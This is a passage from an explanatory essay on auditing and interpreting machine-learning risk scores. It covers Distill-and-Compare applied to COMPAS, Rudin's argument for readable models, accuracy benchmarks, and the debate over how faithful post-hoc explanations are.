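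The test used only one language model and one data set. The data set is well known, so GPT-6 Astra may have seen the trial's results during training. That matters more for the relationships it proposed than for the flaws, which Liu and Yang invented. The flaws were also large, and the only one missed suggests that smaller flaws would be harder to find.

### Comparing a risk score with what happened

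Many auditors can't query the model and have only records of each person's features, score and later outcome. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) introduces an audit for this situation. It distils the score into feature curves, called the mimic model, and fits a second set of curves of the same type to the true outcomes. Subtracting the second set from the first shows where the score assigns more or less risk than the outcomes support. Confidence intervals around each difference help separate real gaps from noise.

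The first tests used scores whose workings were at least partly known. One was a published formula for finding weapons in police stops. It adds 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in clothing. The mimic model recovered these weights and gave every other feature zero. The other was a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The police had released 16 features and said that the score used eight of them. The mimic curves for the other eight, which include race and sex, were flat, although those features helped predict the outcomes.

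The main audit examined COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending, using records that ProPublica collected in Florida. The curves for COMPAS scores and the curves for actual outcomes agreed on the effect of prior offences but disagreed on 18- and 19-year-olds, whom COMPAS scored as low risk even though their actual risk was high. COMPAS also rated African Americans as riskier, and white defendants as less risky, than they were based on actual outcomes.

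A gap between the curves can have several causes. The groups may be small. For example, only 3% of the records were for people aged 18 to 20. COMPAS may be simpler than the outcome model. It may also use features that are missing from the records, which Tan and colleagues devised a way to test. If a missing feature affects both the score and the outcome, both models should make their largest errors on the same people. The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores in the study.

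The fidelity figures support the same conclusion. No mimic of COMPAS, not even a random forest, had an error below 2 on the ten-point scale. If the scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10, an error of 2 would leave almost half of their variance unexplained. Adding 3,000 people with known scores reduced the error only from 2.00 to 1.98.

The race curve is weak evidence about how COMPAS works, because it may reflect missing features that vary with race. Rudin makes the same objection to ProPublica's analysis, which fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores and concluded that they depended on race. A flat curve, as in the Chicago data, is better evidence that a score doesn't depend strongly on a feature, since a feature with a strong effect would rarely have a flat curve. The gap in the race curve still matters to people scored by COMPAS, whatever causes it. But it is measured against recorded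 rearrests, which, as Tan and colleagues say, may be biased by historical discrimination.

A gap can also appear when the classifier is perfect. Suppose outcomes in the running example occur with exactly the probabilities the classifier gives. The mimic curve for x1, fitted to the log-odds by least squares, is 2·x1, so it equals 2 at x1 = 1. The outcome curve, fitted to yes-or-no outcomes by logistic regression, reaches only 1.28 there, because it averages probabilities over x2 and these level off near 1. An auditor would wrongly conclude that the classifier exaggerates the effect of x1. Tan and colleagues used these two kinds of fit, so interactions could have produced some of their gaps. In this example, the gap disappears if the mimic is fitted to the classifier's probabilities with the same logistic loss as the outcome model, or if both models include the surface for x1 and x2.

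### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin would replace COMPAS with a readable model instead of auditing it. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, but a machine-learned list of three rules has similar error rates on the Florida data using only age, sex and the number of prior offences. If each input has a 1% chance of a typing error, and the errors are independent, 73% of COMPAS forms would contain at least one. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is. A judge is supposed to allow for this but may not know that the score leaves it out. With the three-rule list, anyone can see which factors are missing.

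Rudin's argument depends on there being a readable model as accurate as the black box. She supports this partly from experience. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, and her team gained more by reading the results and correcting the data than by changing algorithms. She also gives a theoretical reason, the Rashomon effect, but she only suspects that it is common, so developers have to check for an accurate readable model on each task.

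Someone also has to find the readable model and have a reason to use it. Rudin concedes that building one can take a lot of computation and expert time, and that many organizations lack the staff. She considers this effort small compared with the harm a flawed model can do in a high-stakes setting. A company also can't easily charge for each use of a model that consists of three published rules, and she thinks only policy can overcome this commercial obstacle. She proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

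### How much accuracy a readable model gives up

Liu and Yang's stroke models support her first premise. The logistic regression and the explainable boosting machine predicted death slightly better than the trees and the neural network, so a hospital choosing among the four would have had no reason to pick a black box. Of the 24 planted flaws, 16 were reversals or steps, and a readable model's own curves would have revealed most of those.

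Selbæk and Hammer reach a different conclusion. On their 13 data sets, the black boxes predicted the outcomes slightly better than an additive model did. They lean toward keeping the black box and explaining it, because the explanations conveyed nearly as much about the outcomes as the additive model did. But they attribute the black boxes' extra accuracy to interactions between features, which one-feature curves can't show, so the curves don't explain where that accuracy comes from.

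The running example shows how a small average gap can be concentrated in one group. If outcomes follow the example's log-odds formula exactly, a black box that has learned the formula predicts 70% of them correctly, and an additive model trained on the outcomes predicts 68%. In the strip where x2 is below −2/3, the black box is right 56% of the time and the additive model 44%, which is worse than guessing. Adding one heat map for the feature pair to the additive model would close the gap. A developer should try a readable model with a few such heat maps before concluding that a task needs a black box.

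Recent benchmarks give a mixed picture:

- *TabArena* (*TabArena* (2025)) ranks methods for tabular data, and the top places went to neural networks and boosted trees, mostly tuned and averaged over several versions.
- In *TabAbax* (2026), tabular foundation models lead a ranking of 99 methods on 51 data sets. The ranking uses Elo ratings, which depend on how often one method beats another, so a method can lead by winning often by tiny margins.
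- *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 data sets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, led when the task was to predict a number. For classification there was no stable order, and data set characteristics didn't predict which method would do well.

So a developer building a classifier has to try several readable models. The models this last study forced to be sparse also took much longer to train, which fits Rudin's concession about effort. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) adds that additive models lose accuracy when interactions among many features dominate, but stay competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

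Foundation models may also make readable models easier to build. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a 2024 model that takes a table as input and produces the curves of an additive model in one pass, with no separate training for each data set.

### Whether an explanation has to match the model

Rudin's other main objection is that explanations misdescribe the model. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tests this on a readable model whose feature importances are known exactly. It compares each method's ranking of the features with the true ranking using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. Kernel SHAP's τ was 0.72 after explaining 25 cases and 0.87 after 500. LIME's stayed at about 0.63 however many cases it explained, and its overlap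 with the true top ten features implies that it found only about six of them. LIME reports local slopes, which can differ from importances without being wrong, but it would still have misled a user who wanted the most important features.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general argument, based on how far an explanation narrows down the classifiers that could have produced a given prediction. An explanation is informative if the remaining classifiers form a less complex set, meaning one that is less able to fit random labels. Under this definition, SHAP values for one case are not informative if a person knows only that the classifier is a decision tree, but they are if the person also knows that the tree is shallow.

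Günther and colleagues therefore suggest that developers disclose how simple or stable a classifier is, or give explanations that hold throughout a region. They find it hard to imagine that current local methods could satisfy Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation. Their theorems cover a single explanation given to someone who can't ask anything further. A surrogate fitted to thousands of the classifier's outputs carries far more information, and an auditor with query access can check it on new inputs. Its error on unseen inputs is a formal connection to the original model, so *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) goes too far in saying that the mechanism producing such explanations has none.

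Defenders of post-hoc explanation mostly accept that it is approximate but argue that it can still be useful. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) points out that doctors' explanations often don't match how they reached a judgment either, and that others rely on them anyway. It cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they could see which parts of the image had influenced it. It also cites a study in which explanations helped users predict how a model's output would change with its inputs.

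This is good evidence that an imperfect explanation can help, but the result may not carry over to feature curves because the radiologists saw highlighted images. Hatherley and colleagues also report studies in which explanations made people defer more to the system, or made the team perform worse than it did without them. They suggest asking users for their own judgment before showing them the system's. The comparison with doctors is weaker for classifiers that run on tables, where a readable model may be available instead. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), a direct reply to Rudin, calls for explanations with stated limits and systematic validation, similar to how sciences manage the biases of human experts. Such validation could include planted-flaw tests.

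### Models that someone else owns

Rudin's advice does little to help a defendant who already has a COMPAS score, or a regulator investigating a lender. They need query access or records of past scores. Liu and Yang's audit shows what is possible with query access, and *Distill-and-Compare* shows how much less can be learned from past scores when features are missing.

Her weaker proposal would help them too. If the seller of a score had to publish the accuracy of readable models on the same task, an auditor could see whether the black box was more accurate. The auditor can also make this comparison without the seller's cooperation, because it needs only past scores, features and outcomes. On the COMPAS records, Tan and colleagues' additive outcome model reached an AUC of 0.74 and a random forest 0.73, so the more complex model was no more accurate, at least on those features.
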